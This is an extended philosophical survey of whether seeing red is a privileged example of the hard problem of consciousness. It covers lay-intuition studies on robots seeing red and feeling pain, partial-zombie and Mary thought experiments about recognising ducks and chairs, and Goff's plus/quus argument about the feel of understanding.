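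Levine's question about pain and C-fibres covered both qualitative character ("rather than like that") and subjective character ("rather than nothing at all"). It seems possible to answer the first part without answering the second. If neuroscientists could show that the brain's responses to colours resemble and differ from one another exactly as colour experiences do, so that red could not have looked green, they would have explained why red looks as it does to anyone who sees it, but not yet why seeing it is like anything.

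If that second part is the real puzzle, the subtraction argument is wrong about where it lies. Seeing a patch of red and seeing a thing as a chair are both experiences that someone has, and they differ only in what they are like. Neither would be a better example of the puzzle, except perhaps for teaching.

The choice of example is still relevant on this view, because a state can't be like something for a person without being like something in particular, just as an object can't be coloured without being some particular colour. Anyone studying subjective character therefore has to study it in a particular experience, and seeing red may do as well as any. The view also leaves open whether recognition has a feel, so a conservative can accept it and still say that only sensory states are like anything for anyone.

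Guillot finds that philosophers use "subjective character" for three different ideas: a person's awareness of an experience, their awareness of themselves in having it, and their awareness of the experience as their own. She argues that the first does not imply the other two, and that some clinical cases suggest the three do not always occur together. Only the first fits Kriegel's claim that subjective character is what makes an experience conscious at all. Someone who locates the puzzle in awareness of oneself as the owner of an experience is locating it in something more demanding, which a simple pain might lack.

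### Whether lay people find redness puzzling

Philosophers and scientists often say that the felt qualities of simple sensations are obvious to everybody. If so, redness might be the best example simply because anyone can see the puzzle in it. In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, Sytsma draws a testable prediction from this claim. If merely having experiences makes it obvious that redness and painfulness are qualities of mental states, it should be obvious to people who have never studied philosophy, and they should treat seeing red and feeling pain as the same sort of state. Sytsma believes that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and he expected the prediction to fail.

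Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, tested it with an online survey of philosophers and lay people. Participants read about either a normal man or a simple robot that did not look human. In one story, the man or robot had to find the red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door, and did so. In the other, the red box gave him or it an electric shock, and he or it did not try to move the box again. The survey then asked whether the man or robot saw red, or felt pain. Participants answered on a scale on which 1 meant "clearly no", 4 "not sure" and 7 "clearly yes". Wyrwa gives the average answers:

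| | Man saw red | Man felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

Lay people tended to say that the robot saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people do not share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. All the averages differed significantly from the neutral 4, but the philosophers' 3.48 is not far below it. Philosophers, like lay people, were also more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain, so the two groups may think more alike than the conclusion suggests.

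The basic result is fairly secure. A large project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy included this one, and lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. The same pattern appeared when *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) extended the study across cultures.

The meaning of the result is much less certain. The most common objection is that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having an experience of red, or only using light to tell red things from others, which the robot plainly did. Sytsma replies that if people were divided between two meanings, their answers should have formed two clusters, and they did not. Sytsma and Ozdemir also asked whether the robot "experienced red", and lay people still tended to say yes. But this change of wording may not have helped much. In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer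 found that outside academic writing, the word "experience" mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said the robot, Jimmy, saw the colour because the survey gave them no other way to say that he had registered it. They let participants choose any number of statements from a list, which included "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy identified the green box". Only 7 out of 25 people chose "Jimmy saw green", compared with 16 out of 28 who said this of the man. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma answers that the list must have discouraged people from choosing statements, since only half of them agreed that a normal man had detected green. When he repeated the study with 90 people, 42% said that the robot saw blue. When he changed the statement to "saw the blue box", to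 match the others on the list, slightly more than half agreed with it. This greatly weakens the objection, but slightly more than half is not strong support for a claim about how lay people in general think.

Brian Talbot objected that people had probably answered without much thought. Sytsma and Machery then gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question their first answer, and found that the scores did not correlate with what participants said about the robot. In another study, they printed the story so badly that people had to read it slowly. Most still said that the robot saw blue.

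There is also a simpler explanation for the answers about pain. As Fiala and his colleagues note, everyone in our culture has heard that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. People may have been repeating what they believe about robots, without comparing one kind of experience with another.

### What lay people may have in mind

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that lay people consider whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant when they judge whether a robot can have it. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is usually neither, so people would say that a robot can see red but not feel pain. Sytsma later gave up this explanation. He now thinks lay people regard colours as qualities of the surfaces of objects and pains as qualities of parts of the body, and regard neither as a quality of the mind.

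Reuter reviews the evidence for this in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*. In a study by Reuter and Sytsma, participants read about wounded soldiers who say they feel no pain until the battle is over. About 70% said such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. The evidence on colour is more mixed. In one study, 72% of people gave answers that imply colours belong to objects, but in an earlier study people divided almost evenly. Still, anyone who thinks a tomato's redness belongs to the tomato has no obvious reason to wonder how a brain could produce it.

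Psychologists have also asked which mental capacities people group together. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 1,200 people to compare pairs of characters, such as a frog and a fetus, and say which was more capable of, for example, feeling hunger. The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, pain and fear, while agency included planning, thought and memory. This division is close to the one in the subtraction argument, but the researchers did not ask about seeing colours.

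Kara Weisman and colleagues asked each participant about a much wider range of capacities in a single being, such as a beetle or a robot. The capacities fell into three groups. The first included hunger and pain, the second included social feelings such as pride and embarrassment, and the third included seeing, remembering things and making choices. So lay people group seeing with the capacities that the subtraction argument removes to isolate what is puzzling. Reuter points out, however, that people group dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with feelings. Perhaps they notice that colours have a felt side only when they think about colours in the mind, as in a dream, rather than about coloured objects.

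### Asking directly about the puzzle

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked whether experience is hard to explain, which none of these surveys did. He used pain because he thought it the example most likely to make people see a problem. He told 58 people that every experience of pain involves activity in a certain region of the brain, and that the exact location of the activity determines whether the pain is throbbing or stabbing. Of these people, 81% agreed that the activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79% agreed that the feeling of pain just is that activity. They agreed about as readily with similar statements about water and H2O, although philosophers have often used water as a contrast to pain.

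The answers depended on how Díaz introduced the question. He told another 60 people that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, and that the relation between them is still controversial. This time only 47% agreed that the activity fully explains pain, and 57% agreed that pain is nothing more than the activity. In a final study with 119 people, those who had a lower opinion of the scientific findings were more likely to see a gap between pain and the brain. People who said they paid a lot of attention to their feelings were no more likely than others to see one.

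Díaz takes this as a sign that there may be no hard problem. Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, similarly asks why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when so few people find it intuitive. Both conclusions go too far. As Díaz admits, it is unclear what people meant by "fully explains". Some may have meant only that brain activity causes pain, which Chalmers could accept. People can also overlook a real problem until someone points it out. But even when Díaz set out both sides to 60 people, only about a quarter gave reasons to do with pain itself, such as that it is more than brain activity. About as many said the science was not good or complete enough.

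Other results suggest that lay people are less confident about physical explanation than Díaz's first study implies. Sytsma and Melissa Snater asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of them. On a seven-point scale, people gave the statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured an average rating of only 4.25. This seems to reflect doubt that a body and brain are enough for feeling, but the researchers did not ask about purely physical features, so they cannot rule out that people simply doubted the copy would work.

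These surveys weaken one reason for choosing redness, that its mystery is obvious to everyone. Pain seems to be a better example for people new to the subject, and Díaz expects even fewer of them to see a problem about colour than about pain. Redness may still be a good example in an argument, because Jackson and Levine give reasons to think physical explanations leave something out and do not rely on everyone having already noticed this.

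Wyrwa's more basic complaint about this research is that seeing red and feeling pain have much in common besides phenomenal character. Both happen automatically, for example, and both carry information that may matter for survival. So even if lay people had treated the two states alike, that would not have shown that they were thinking about how the states feel. Wyrwa thinks researchers should test the whole range of states that philosophers call phenomenal, and some that they do not. Chalmers makes the related point that people might have separate concepts of how pain feels and how colours look, without one concept that covers both.

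In the sixteen papers that Wyrwa compares, researchers asked about bodily feelings, emotions, perceptions and occasionally imagination. None asked about conscious thoughts, so there is no comparable evidence on whether lay people would find the experience of understanding something more or less puzzling than the experience of seeing red.

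## Three thought experiments tried on a colour and on a chair

Philosophers who believe in an explanatory gap usually argue from the inverted spectrum, Mary and the zombie, rather than from what seems obvious to everyone. One can tell these stories about recognising a chair as well as about seeing a colour. If recognition also leaves a gap, seeing a chair as a chair is itself an example of the hard problem, and redness is at most a more convenient one. Some philosophers conclude that recognition has no feel of its own if it leaves no gap.

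Carruthers and Veillet argued for that conclusion in 2011. In *Gappiness and the Case for Liberalism about Phenomenal Properties* (2016), Tom McClelland, a liberal, reduces their argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. No non-sensory property of experience seems to leave an explanatory gap.
2. A property is phenomenal only if it seems to leave an explanatory gap.
3. So there are no non-sensory phenomenal properties.

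One example of a non-sensory property would be whatever is duck-like about seeing something as a duck, beyond its colours and outline. The second premise requires only an apparent gap, so physicalists who expect science to close the gap can accept it. The premise also fits the way many philosophers introduce the subject. Uriah Kriegel even defines phenomenal consciousness as whatever property is actually responsible for the mystery of consciousness.

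In *Is All Phenomenology Presentational?*, Forrest separates the question of which mental states have phenomenal character from the question of what marks a state as having it. Introspection had not settled the first question. Carruthers and Veillet proposed an apparent gap as the mark. If phenomenal character always comes with such a gap, we can look for the gap instead.

### Why concepts might leave no gap

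Carruthers and Veillet base the first premise on a physicalist explanation of the gap, which they defended in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. On this explanation, people have special concepts for their own experiences, which they use when they attend to an experience and think of it simply as *this*. These concepts are isolated, in that nothing anyone knows in physical or functional terms entails that one of them applies. The ordinary concept of red is not isolated, because it is linked to the concept of a surface, and we revise our judgments about what is red when we learn that the lighting is odd. But however much a person learns about eyes and brains, they can still think that all of it might be true while *this* was absent or different. Carruthers and Veillet say this is why we can imagine zombies and inverted colours, and why Mary has new thoughts when she leaves her room, even if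 experiences are entirely physical.

Since this explanation relies on concepts, it works only if concepts do not raise the same puzzle. Carruthers and Veillet assumed in that paper that they do not. They admitted that this was controversial, but pointed out that cognitive scientists explain a great deal in terms of what thoughts are about without mentioning phenomenal consciousness. So in 2011 their explanation was at stake as well as the feel of seeing ducks, because if thinking left a gap too, they would have explained one gap with another. Chalmers rejects their explanation in any case, arguing in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that no feature of these concepts powerful enough to explain the gap could itself be explained in physical terms.

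In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) explains how Carruthers and Veillet apply the idea of isolation to thoughts. To produce a gap, a concept has to be isolated, but it also has to reveal something about the nature of what it refers to. Pitt's example is the description "Kierkegaard's favourite concept". Nobody can work out from the description alone which concept that is, but this isn't mysterious. If you think about the concept of a duck in a way that reveals which concept it is, you have to use that concept. Your thought then contains the concept it is about, so the two are not isolated from each other, and Carruthers and Veillet conclude that there can be no gap between them.

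Pitt thinks that explanatory gaps come from our direct experience of a quality, not from how we conceive of it. He also rejects a related argument by Carruthers and Veillet, who point out that nobody can say what the taste of pineapple is, whereas anyone can say what a concept is a concept of, such as coffee or a rose. Pitt answers, rightly it seems, that we can say just as easily what a sensory experience is an experience of. He adds that what it is like to think something is as hard to describe as any taste, but a conservative will not accept that there is anything to describe.

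### Swapping the duck and the rabbit

Many philosophers find it easy to imagine a physical and functional duplicate of us whose experiences of red and green are reversed, so redness passes the inversion test. To test recognition, Carruthers and Veillet use the duck-rabbit, a line drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. The lines stay the same, so any difference we swap must come from recognising the drawing as one animal or the other.

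Suppose you see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck. Carruthers and Veillet think you can't sensibly ask why this duck-like experience represents a duck and not a rabbit. They also think you can't imagine a duplicate who has your duck-like experience when seeing the drawing as a rabbit, and your rabbit-like experience when seeing it as a duck. The same seems true of thoughts. It is hard to imagine a duplicate who thinks that ducks are cute but has the experience you have when you think that rabbits are cute.

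Likewise, a person can see a low wooden block first as a stool and then as a small table. But it is hard to make sense of a duplicate of that person who has the stool-like experience when seeing the block as a table, because it is unclear what would make the experience stool-like.

McClelland accepts this result. He knows that some people say they can imagine such swaps, but he does not want the case for liberalism to depend on them. Pitt is more confident, and thinks we can imagine two physically identical people meeting a frog, with only one of them thinking of frogs.

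Pitt also argues that the same reasoning applies to colours and concepts. If an experience represents whatever outside property causes it, two people can look at the sky and both represent blue, even though it looks different to each of them. If the feel of an experience determines what it represents, they can't, because a different feel would represent a different colour. Pitt thinks the same two options exist for concepts. He believes that the content of a thought is its feel, so he concludes that nobody could have the feel of one thought and the content of another. He adds that this impossibility is no evidence against thoughts having a feel. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why people find the colour swap so much easier to imagine.

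McClelland objects instead to treating invertibility as the test of phenomenal character. If it were, every experience that conservatives themselves count as phenomenal should be invertible, and some are not. His main example, taken from Bayne, is seeing a cube. There is plainly something it is like to see one, but it is hard to imagine a duplicate who, when shown a cube, has the experience we have of a sphere. The same goes for texture, solidity and distance.

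Carruthers and Veillet reply that you can look at a cube and think that this very experience might not have represented a cube. If physics were very different, experiences like this one might have tracked spheres. McClelland answers that an inverted duplicate has to match us in every physical and functional respect, and the creature in their example does not. Carruthers and Veillet also observe that some experiences of this general kind can be inverted, but a single phenomenal property that resists inversion is enough to refute the claim that all of them are invertible.

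McClelland adds examples from smell and taste. Colours form a roughly symmetrical arrangement, so each colour has an opposite to swap with. The arrangement of smells is much more complicated, and McClelland is not sure he can conceive of how a rose would smell to someone with an inverted sense of smell. He has no idea what the opposite of umami, the savoury taste, would be. Umami makes other flavours seem stronger, so perhaps its opposite would make them seem weaker. But then the duplicate, being functionally the same as us, would report stronger flavours while tasting weaker ones.

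These examples are less convincing than shape. We can suppose that a rose smells to a duplicate the way coffee smells to us, even if smells have no opposites. McClelland considers a looser test like this, which only requires the duplicate's experience to be different from ours. He says that parallel objections apply to this test, but that it is less clear that recognition would fail it. The objections do not seem to apply to smells, but they do apply to shape, which is enough for his argument.

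### The tomato expert

Bayne adapts Mary's story to recognition by imagining an expert who knows every physical fact about what happens when people see things as tomatoes, but has never seen anything as a tomato herself. Bayne doubts that she would learn anything new when she first did, and McClelland agrees. We can tell the same story about someone who grew up sitting on cushions and knew every physical fact about how people recognise chairs. The first chair she saw might interest her, but it is hard to say what seeing it as a chair would teach her.

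She might learn nothing because recognition has no feel, or because she could already work out what recognition would be like. Someone who knows all about tomato perception must have the concept of a tomato, and if she has seen other round red things, she may be able to imagine seeing one of them as a tomato. Mary, however, has nothing in her black-and-white room from which to put together an experience of red.

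Shape gives some support to the second explanation. Bayne points out that the Mary test would exclude shape and motion, as well as recognition, from phenomenal character. Someone who had studied cubes thoroughly and had seen edges and corners would hardly be surprised by what it is like to see a cube. Bayne calls the view that shape and motion have no place in phenomenal character "über-conservatism" and finds it highly implausible. If he is right, an experience can have phenomenal character without surprising an expert.

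Some liberals, including Charles Siewert and Philip Goff, think that a version of Mary's story works for thinking. Pitt thinks it can't be the usual version, because Mary could not learn all the physical facts about thinking without thinking, and so would already know what it is like. He compares this to an acid that dissolves a strip of litmus paper before the paper can change colour, where the lack of a colour change is no evidence that theliquid isn't an acid.

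Pitt offers two replacements. In the first, a device in Mary's room blocks conscious thought, but she knows the physical facts unconsciously. When the device is switched off, she thinks consciously for the first time. Pitt admits that the only new things for her might be the images and feelings that accompany thinking. So he imagines a stronger device that stops all thought, conscious or not, but leaves her sensations intact. She hears people speak and reacts normally to sounds and colours, but does nothing when asked to solve a simple logic problem. Pitt expects that when this device is switched off, she will learn what it is like to think.

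A person who has never had a thought might learn what it is like to think when she first has one, but this would not show that the physical facts leave it out. Jackson's experiment requires someone who already knows the physical facts, and a person who has never had a thought presumably knows none.

### A twin who sees no duck

McClelland relies most on the zombie thought experiment. A property passes the zombie test if we can imagine, at least at first sight, that we have it and that a physical and functional duplicate of us lacks it. An ordinary zombie doesn't help us decide about recognition, because it has no experiences at all. A conservative can say that when we imagine one, we remove colours, shapes, sounds and images, and that our experience contains nothing else to remove.

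McClelland therefore imagines a partial zombie, a twin who matches you in every physical and functional respect and has all your sensory experiences, which for McClelland means everything that conservatives count as phenomenal. If this twin still lacks something, it must be non-sensory. Kriegel also imagines a partial zombie, but his has the feel of thinking and no sensations.

You and your twin both look at the duck-rabbit, and McClelland follows you through three moments:

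1. You see lines on a page but do not see them as anything. Your twin sees the same lines, and your experiences are much the same.
2. You see the lines as a duck. Your brain changes, and you are now ready to say that it is a picture of a duck. You may also imagine a duck, hear the word "duck" in your head, have a feeling of recognition, or attend to different parts of the drawing. All of this happens to your twin too.
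3. You switch to seeing a rabbit. Again your twin's brain, readiness to speak, images, emotions and attention change exactly as yours do.

McClelland thinks your experience has not always matched your twin's. The drawing has looked three different ways to you, but in one important sense it has looked the same to your twin at all three moments. Since your twin shares your physical make-up, behaviour and sensations, McClelland concludes that your experience has a non-sensory feel that your twin's lacks. No actual patient is like your twin, a partial zombie who has all your abilities. People with agnosia may lose the same feel, but they also lose abilities.

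The same story works for a chair. Some modern chairs are a single curved sheet of plastic, and a visitor to a design museum may see a red curve for a moment before seeing a chair. The visitor's twin would say "chair" at the same instant. The plastic would look just as red and curved to the twin, but if McClelland is right, it would not look like a chair to the twin in the way it does to the visitor.

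A partial zombie that lacked only the experience of red would still look at the plastic and call it red. Anyone who can imagine this zombie knows exactly what it is missing, but it is much harder to be sure that the other twin is missing anything.

Carruthers and Veillet briefly discuss a zombie of this kind. They grant that it seems conceivable, but say we cannot tell whether its concepts are unable to form part of what its experience is like or just fail to cause the changes in attention and imagery that ours cause. McClelland replies that he has ruled out a failure to cause sensory changes, because his twin has every sensory change that you have.

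McClelland then makes the story stricter. Suppose you come to see the duck with no sensory change: no images, no emotion, no shift of attention. Your twin's experience then stays the same, but in his view yours changes, because you now see a duck, and that change cannot be sensory.

This is unlikely to persuade a conservative, who will say that if nothing sensory changed, nothing changed in what it was like for you, and you merely became ready to say "duck". It is also doubtful whether people can imagine what McClelland asks them to. When most of us see the duck, the lines seem to form a pattern, and someone who tries to imagine seeing it without any sensory change may still be imagining the lines doing this.

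McClelland tells a parallel story about language, adapted from one by Terence Horgan. You know a little French. Someone says a sentence and you don't understand it, but when they repeat it you realise it means that ducks are cute. Your twin also needs to hear the sentence twice, then says it agrees. If you come to hear the breaks between words more clearly, or picture a duck, so does your twin. McClelland thinks that only you experience what the sentence means.

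Carruthers and Veillet objected that a zombie story about thought would be incoherent, since the thought that polar bears are endangered must be about polar bears being endangered. McClelland agrees that the thought must have that content, but says his story allows for this, because the twin in it has a thought with the same content as yours and lacks only the feel of having it.

He calls this an intuition pump, meaning a story designed to prompt a judgment, and does not offer it as a proof. He admits that he may be able to do little to persuade a reader who finds the partial zombie inconceivable. He expects such a stalemate in any debate that relies so heavily on reflection about experience, and he does not count it against his argument.

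### Which test to trust

In the table, the verdicts on inversion and zombies are McClelland's. The verdicts on Mary are Jackson's for redness and taste, and Bayne's for shape and recognition.

| | Inversion | Mary | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The taste of umami | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The shape of a cube | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Seeing something as a duck or a chair | Fails | Fails | Passes |

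McClelland trusts the zombie test because it is the only one of the three that shape passes, and hardly anyone wants to deny that there is something it is like to see a shape. This is a good reason to reject inversion and Mary as tests of whether an experience has phenomenal character, though they may still show something else. Inversion raises half of Levine's question about pain, why it feels one way and not another, and the zombie case raises the other half, why it feels like anything. McClelland suggests that there may be more than one explanatory gap.

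If there are two gaps, redness is special because it presents both. It seems that red could have looked some other way, and also that it could have looked no way at all. The look of a cube is puzzling only in the second respect. Redness is therefore the better example for asking why experiences have the particular feels they do. But it is no better than the look of a cube for asking why there is any experience, and no better than seeing a chair as a chair, provided that this has a feel of its own.

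McClelland's argument depends on the claim that any property that passes the zombie test is phenomenal. He takes this idea from Horgan, who proposed using zombie stories as a criterion for which kinds of phenomenal character exist. Defining a zombie as a duplicate without phenomenal character would seem to make the claim true by definition, but the test would then tell us nothing, because we would have to know which properties were phenomenal before we could say what the zombie lacked. McClelland therefore treats passing the test as a symptom of phenomenal character, and accepts that a symptom can in principle occur without the condition.

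A conservative could use this to grant that the twin lacks something but deny that what it lacks is phenomenal. McClelland thinks this position would be awkward. The conservative would have to give up the zombie test as a guide to phenomenal character, and could not use the inversion test instead, because shape fails it. They would also have to say that our experience includes two sorts of property that seem to resist physical explanation, and that only the sensory sort is phenomenal, without being able to say how the two differ.

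More tentatively, McClelland appeals to the common idea that people are aware of phenomenal properties in a way that they are aware of nothing else. The conservative would have to say that we are aware of sensory properties in this way and of non-sensory ones in some other way, and again it is hard to see what the difference could be. Finally, he asks how the conservative would answer someone who refused to count itches and other bodily sensations as phenomenal. Pointing out that a zombie does not have them would not help.

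All this is persuasive if the twin really does lack something, but most conservatives will deny that it does. Nor is everything that we cannot deduce from the physical facts phenomenal. A reader could not work out from a complete physical description of the world which person in it they were, and nobody thinks that being a particular person is therefore a felt quality. McClelland reasonably sets such facts aside at the start, but they still show that an apparent gap does not always come from a felt quality.

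McClelland also defends the converse claim, that everything phenomenal passes the zombie test. One possible counterexample is Ned Block's view that some experiences have phenomenal character even though the person has no access to them in thought. McClelland asks why we should call such states phenomenal. If it is because they resist physical explanation, we should be able to imagine a duplicate of the person without them, so they pass the test. Otherwise, they look like ordinary unconscious states.

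Phenomenal character might instead resemble water. People first identified water by how it looks and behaves, and chemists later discovered that it is H2O, so a liquid could seem just like water but be something else. Phenomenal character might likewise turn out to be a certain type of brain state, in which case recognition might seem to leave a gap without being a state of that type. McClelland allows this, but nobody has an uncontroversial description of that brain state, so he thinks we have to rely on more superficial signs, and that passing the zombie test is the best one we have.

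This makes McClelland's conclusion provisional. If neuroscientists found a feature shared by the brain activity behind seeing red, tasting umami and seeing a cube, they could check whether it also occurs when someone recognises a chair. The results might support or count against his conclusion, and would not depend on what anyone can imagine.

### Would the twin understand anything?

In 2017 Carruthers and Veillet returned to the subject to answer Horgan, one of whose examples is a partial zombie called Andy. According to Pitt, they replied that a functional duplicate of a thinker would process the meaning of what people said to it, believe that it knew exactly what they had said, and be able to report it. Pitt thinks this begs the question, because unless the duplicate understood, it would only seem to do these things. He finds it clearly conceivable that a creature could talk and act as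 if it understood when it did not.

McClelland's zombie twin understands the French sentence and lacks only the feel of understanding it. Pitt's zombie is stranger, because on Pitt's view of content, a duplicate without that feel would have no thoughts at all. Some philosophers would call this inconceivable because, if thinking is a matter of how a brain functions, a physical duplicate of a thinker must think, just as a physical duplicate of a living person must be alive. Pitt answers that it is at least conceivable that thinking is not a matter of function, and that a duplicate without thoughts is therefore conceivable too.

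This defence is rather weak. Before anyone knew how cells work, people could likewise have conceived of life as something other than chemistry, and of a lifeless duplicate of a living body. That apparent gap closed as biologists learned the details. Pitt needs an argument that the gap for thought will not close in the same way. Chalmers has such an argument for redness, but one for thought is harder to make because thought looks much more like a function.

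In the comments on The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), Carruthers has since said that he thinks all these stories arise from globally broadcast nonconceptual content. Nonconceptual content is what a perception represents without the help of concepts, such as an exact shade of red. The brain broadcasts this content globally when it makes the content available to many systems at once, including those that a person uses to reason and to report what they see. On this account, the puzzle arises from seeing a chair's redness, not from judging that it is a chair. But Carruthers denies that redness involves any property beyond the broadcast content, so he thinks the puzzle, properly understood, leaves nothing to explain.

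Carruthers supports this by considering what zombies would think. A functional duplicate of him would have isolated concepts for its own states, just as he does, and would therefore conclude that there could be a creature exactly like itself but without *this*, the feel of seeing red. Someone who knew only the physical and functional facts could predict this conclusion. Carruthers takes this as sufficient reason to believe that the duplicate has whatever he has.

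Anyone who believes in the hard problem will reject that conclusion about redness. But the same point also undermines McClelland's use of his partial zombie. This twin would look at the duck-rabbit and sincerely report a change in its experience that no sensation could explain. It would write the same article defending liberalism and be wrong about its own experience. So McClelland's report that seeing the duck adds something non-sensory is weaker evidence than it appears, since he would give the same report if it added nothing. A similar doubt applies to redness, but liberals and conservatives already agree that seeing red has a feel. They disagree about whether recognition has one, and reports like McClelland's are a large part of the evidence that it does.

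## The argument that understanding deepens the puzzle

Bayne's tomato expert seemed to learn nothing when she first saw something as a tomato, but she already knew that the people she studied were seeing things as tomatoes. Working this out from their brains alone would have been much harder. In 2012 Philip Goff argued that nobody could work out people's understanding of words from their brains alone, and that this makes understanding a distinctive and severe problem for physicalists. If he is right, philosophers who illustrate the hard problem only with redness and pain leave part of it out.

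### Plus and quus

Goff's argument uses an example that Saul Kripke published in 1982 in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic objects that you should have said 5, because until now you have used "plus" to mean a different operation, called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* writes this operation as ⊕ and defines it as follows:

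- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 12 quus 10 is 22, just like 12 plus 10, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both operations. The sceptic, whom Verheggen describes as "bizarre" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, asks which fact about you made it true that you meant plus rather than quus. He does not dispute your memory or your arithmetic, including that 68 plus 57 is 125.

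If you say that you were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot, the sceptic can reply that perhaps by "count" you meant *quount*, which differs from counting as quus differs from addition. If you say instead that you were disposed to answer 125 if asked, that rules out this version of quus, but the sceptic can switch to an operation that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If your dispositions determined what you mean, a person who regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" would be correctly doing something else rather than adding badly. And a disposition determines only what you will say, not what you ought to say given what you mean by "plus".

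Kripke's sceptic also considers whether meaning "plus" might have a special feel, and rejects this. According to Pautz's *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Kripke compared such a feel to a depression that is not about anything. Some liberals answer that the feel of a thought, unlike such a depression, has a meaning built in. Galen Strawson asks how experience could ever make a thought determinately about one thing, and replies, "It just can." Pautz complains, with some justice, that liberals have offered little more than this assertion.

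The problem also arises outside arithmetic. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, and asked what makes a word refer to one and not the other. Similarly, wherever there is a chair, there are also four legs, a seat and a back joined together, so we can ask what makes a person see the thing as a chair and not as a set of joined chair parts.

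### Goff's version of Mary

In Goff's story, a man hears someone say "plus" and understands it. Mary knows everything physical about what is going on in his brain. Saad (2024), in *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?*, sets out the argument in steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. Mary knows all the intrinsic physical facts about the man, which means the facts about what is going on inside him, without his history or surroundings.
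2. Consciousness is inside the head.
3. So if there is a physical fact about what he experiences "plus" as meaning, Mary knows it.
4. Mary does not know what he experiences "plus" as meaning.
5. When she gains access to the feel of his understanding, she learns that he experiences "plus" as meaning plus and not quus.
6. So there is a non-physical fact about what his understanding is like.

The second premise matters because physicalists usually explain meaning partly by things outside the head, such as what causes a thought or what a brain state evolved to do. Goff's Mary doesn't have these outside facts. If the man consciously experiences the word as meaning plus, and consciousness is inside the head, then that meaning should be among the facts she has, but no list of firing neurons seems to contain it.

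Pautz shares Goff's doubts about explaining meaning from inside the head, but thinks Goff missed the best argument for them. To think about the number four is to stand in some relation to it. If thinking depended only on the inside of the head, a brain that had always been in a vat, with no causal or behavioural connection to anything outside, could also stand in this relation. Pautz concludes that the relation could not then be physical.

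Saad supports Goff's general idea but thinks the argument makes three unnecessary assumptions. The first is that consciousness is inside the head. Some philosophers believe that seeing a tree consists partly in a relation to the tree itself, or in a brain state that tracks the tree. They can say that Mary has not been given all the relevant physical facts.

Goff also assumes that the man experiences a meaning as exact as plus. Some liberals think the feel of a thought only partly determines what it is about. Others think the feel belongs to an attitude, such as judging or wondering, whatever the thought is about. Bayne and McClelland raised a related difficulty, which Lennon discusses in *In Defense of Cognitive Phenomenology*. If what a thought is about determines how it feels, thinking that there is a blue wall in front of you ought to feel something like seeing one, and it does not seem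 to. Lennon replies that this difficulty also faces those who don't believe that thoughts have a feel.

The third assumption concerns the words "and not quus", which mean that something is absent. Physicalists claim that the physical facts settle everything once we add that nothing else exists. They never claimed that the physical facts alone could establish every absence. Those facts alone do not rule out ghosts, for example. If Mary may also add that nothing else exists, she can infer that the man is not having some extra, undetected experience of quus.

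### Saad's repaired version

Saad also wants to make sure that what Mary learns is really about understanding. Goff's Mary starts without knowing how anything feels to the man, so perhaps she learns only how the word sounds to him and which images it brings to mind. Saad therefore gives her much more information. He also lets her assume throughout that she has all the positive facts of the kinds she has been given. His version is short:

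1. Mary knows all the physical facts about the man, and all the facts about his sensory experience.
2. When she gains access to the feel of his understanding, she learns a further fact about it.
3. So this fact is distinct from all the physical and sensory facts.

Saad takes this to support dualism, the view that experiences and physical states are distinct and that neither is grounded in the other. The second premise does not mention plus or quus, so readers can use whichever example of the feel of thinking they find most convincing.

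The repaired version avoids Goff's three assumptions but loses most of the support that quus provided. This Mary knows how the man learned arithmetic, what he would say if someone asked him for 68 plus 57, and what counting looks and sounds like to him. She might therefore be able to tell that he means plus. Saad needs only that she might know this and still not know what it is like for him to understand the word. But a conservative will say that someone who knows all the man's sensations, images and emotions has nothing left to learn about what anything is like for him. Saad accepts that conservatives will reject his second premise, and claims only that it is plausible if liberalism is true.

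### Two advantages that Saad rejects

Goff thought that his argument stood up better than Jackson's to two replies. According to the ability reply, Mary gains only new abilities. According to the old-fact reply, she only comes to know an old fact in a new way. Goff answered both by saying that his Mary can now rule out a possibility she couldn't before, that the man experiences "plus" as meaning quus. Ruling this out does look like learning a new fact.

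Saad agrees that Goff's case deepens the puzzle, but says the reason has nothing to do with understanding. Goff describes what Mary learns as a contrast, plus *rather than* quus, and we can describe colour the same way: Jackson's Mary learns that ripe tomatoes look like this rather than black or white. Goff's Mary also has more left to discover, because Goff limits her knowledge to the inside of the man's head, and we could limit what Jackson's Mary knows just as easily.

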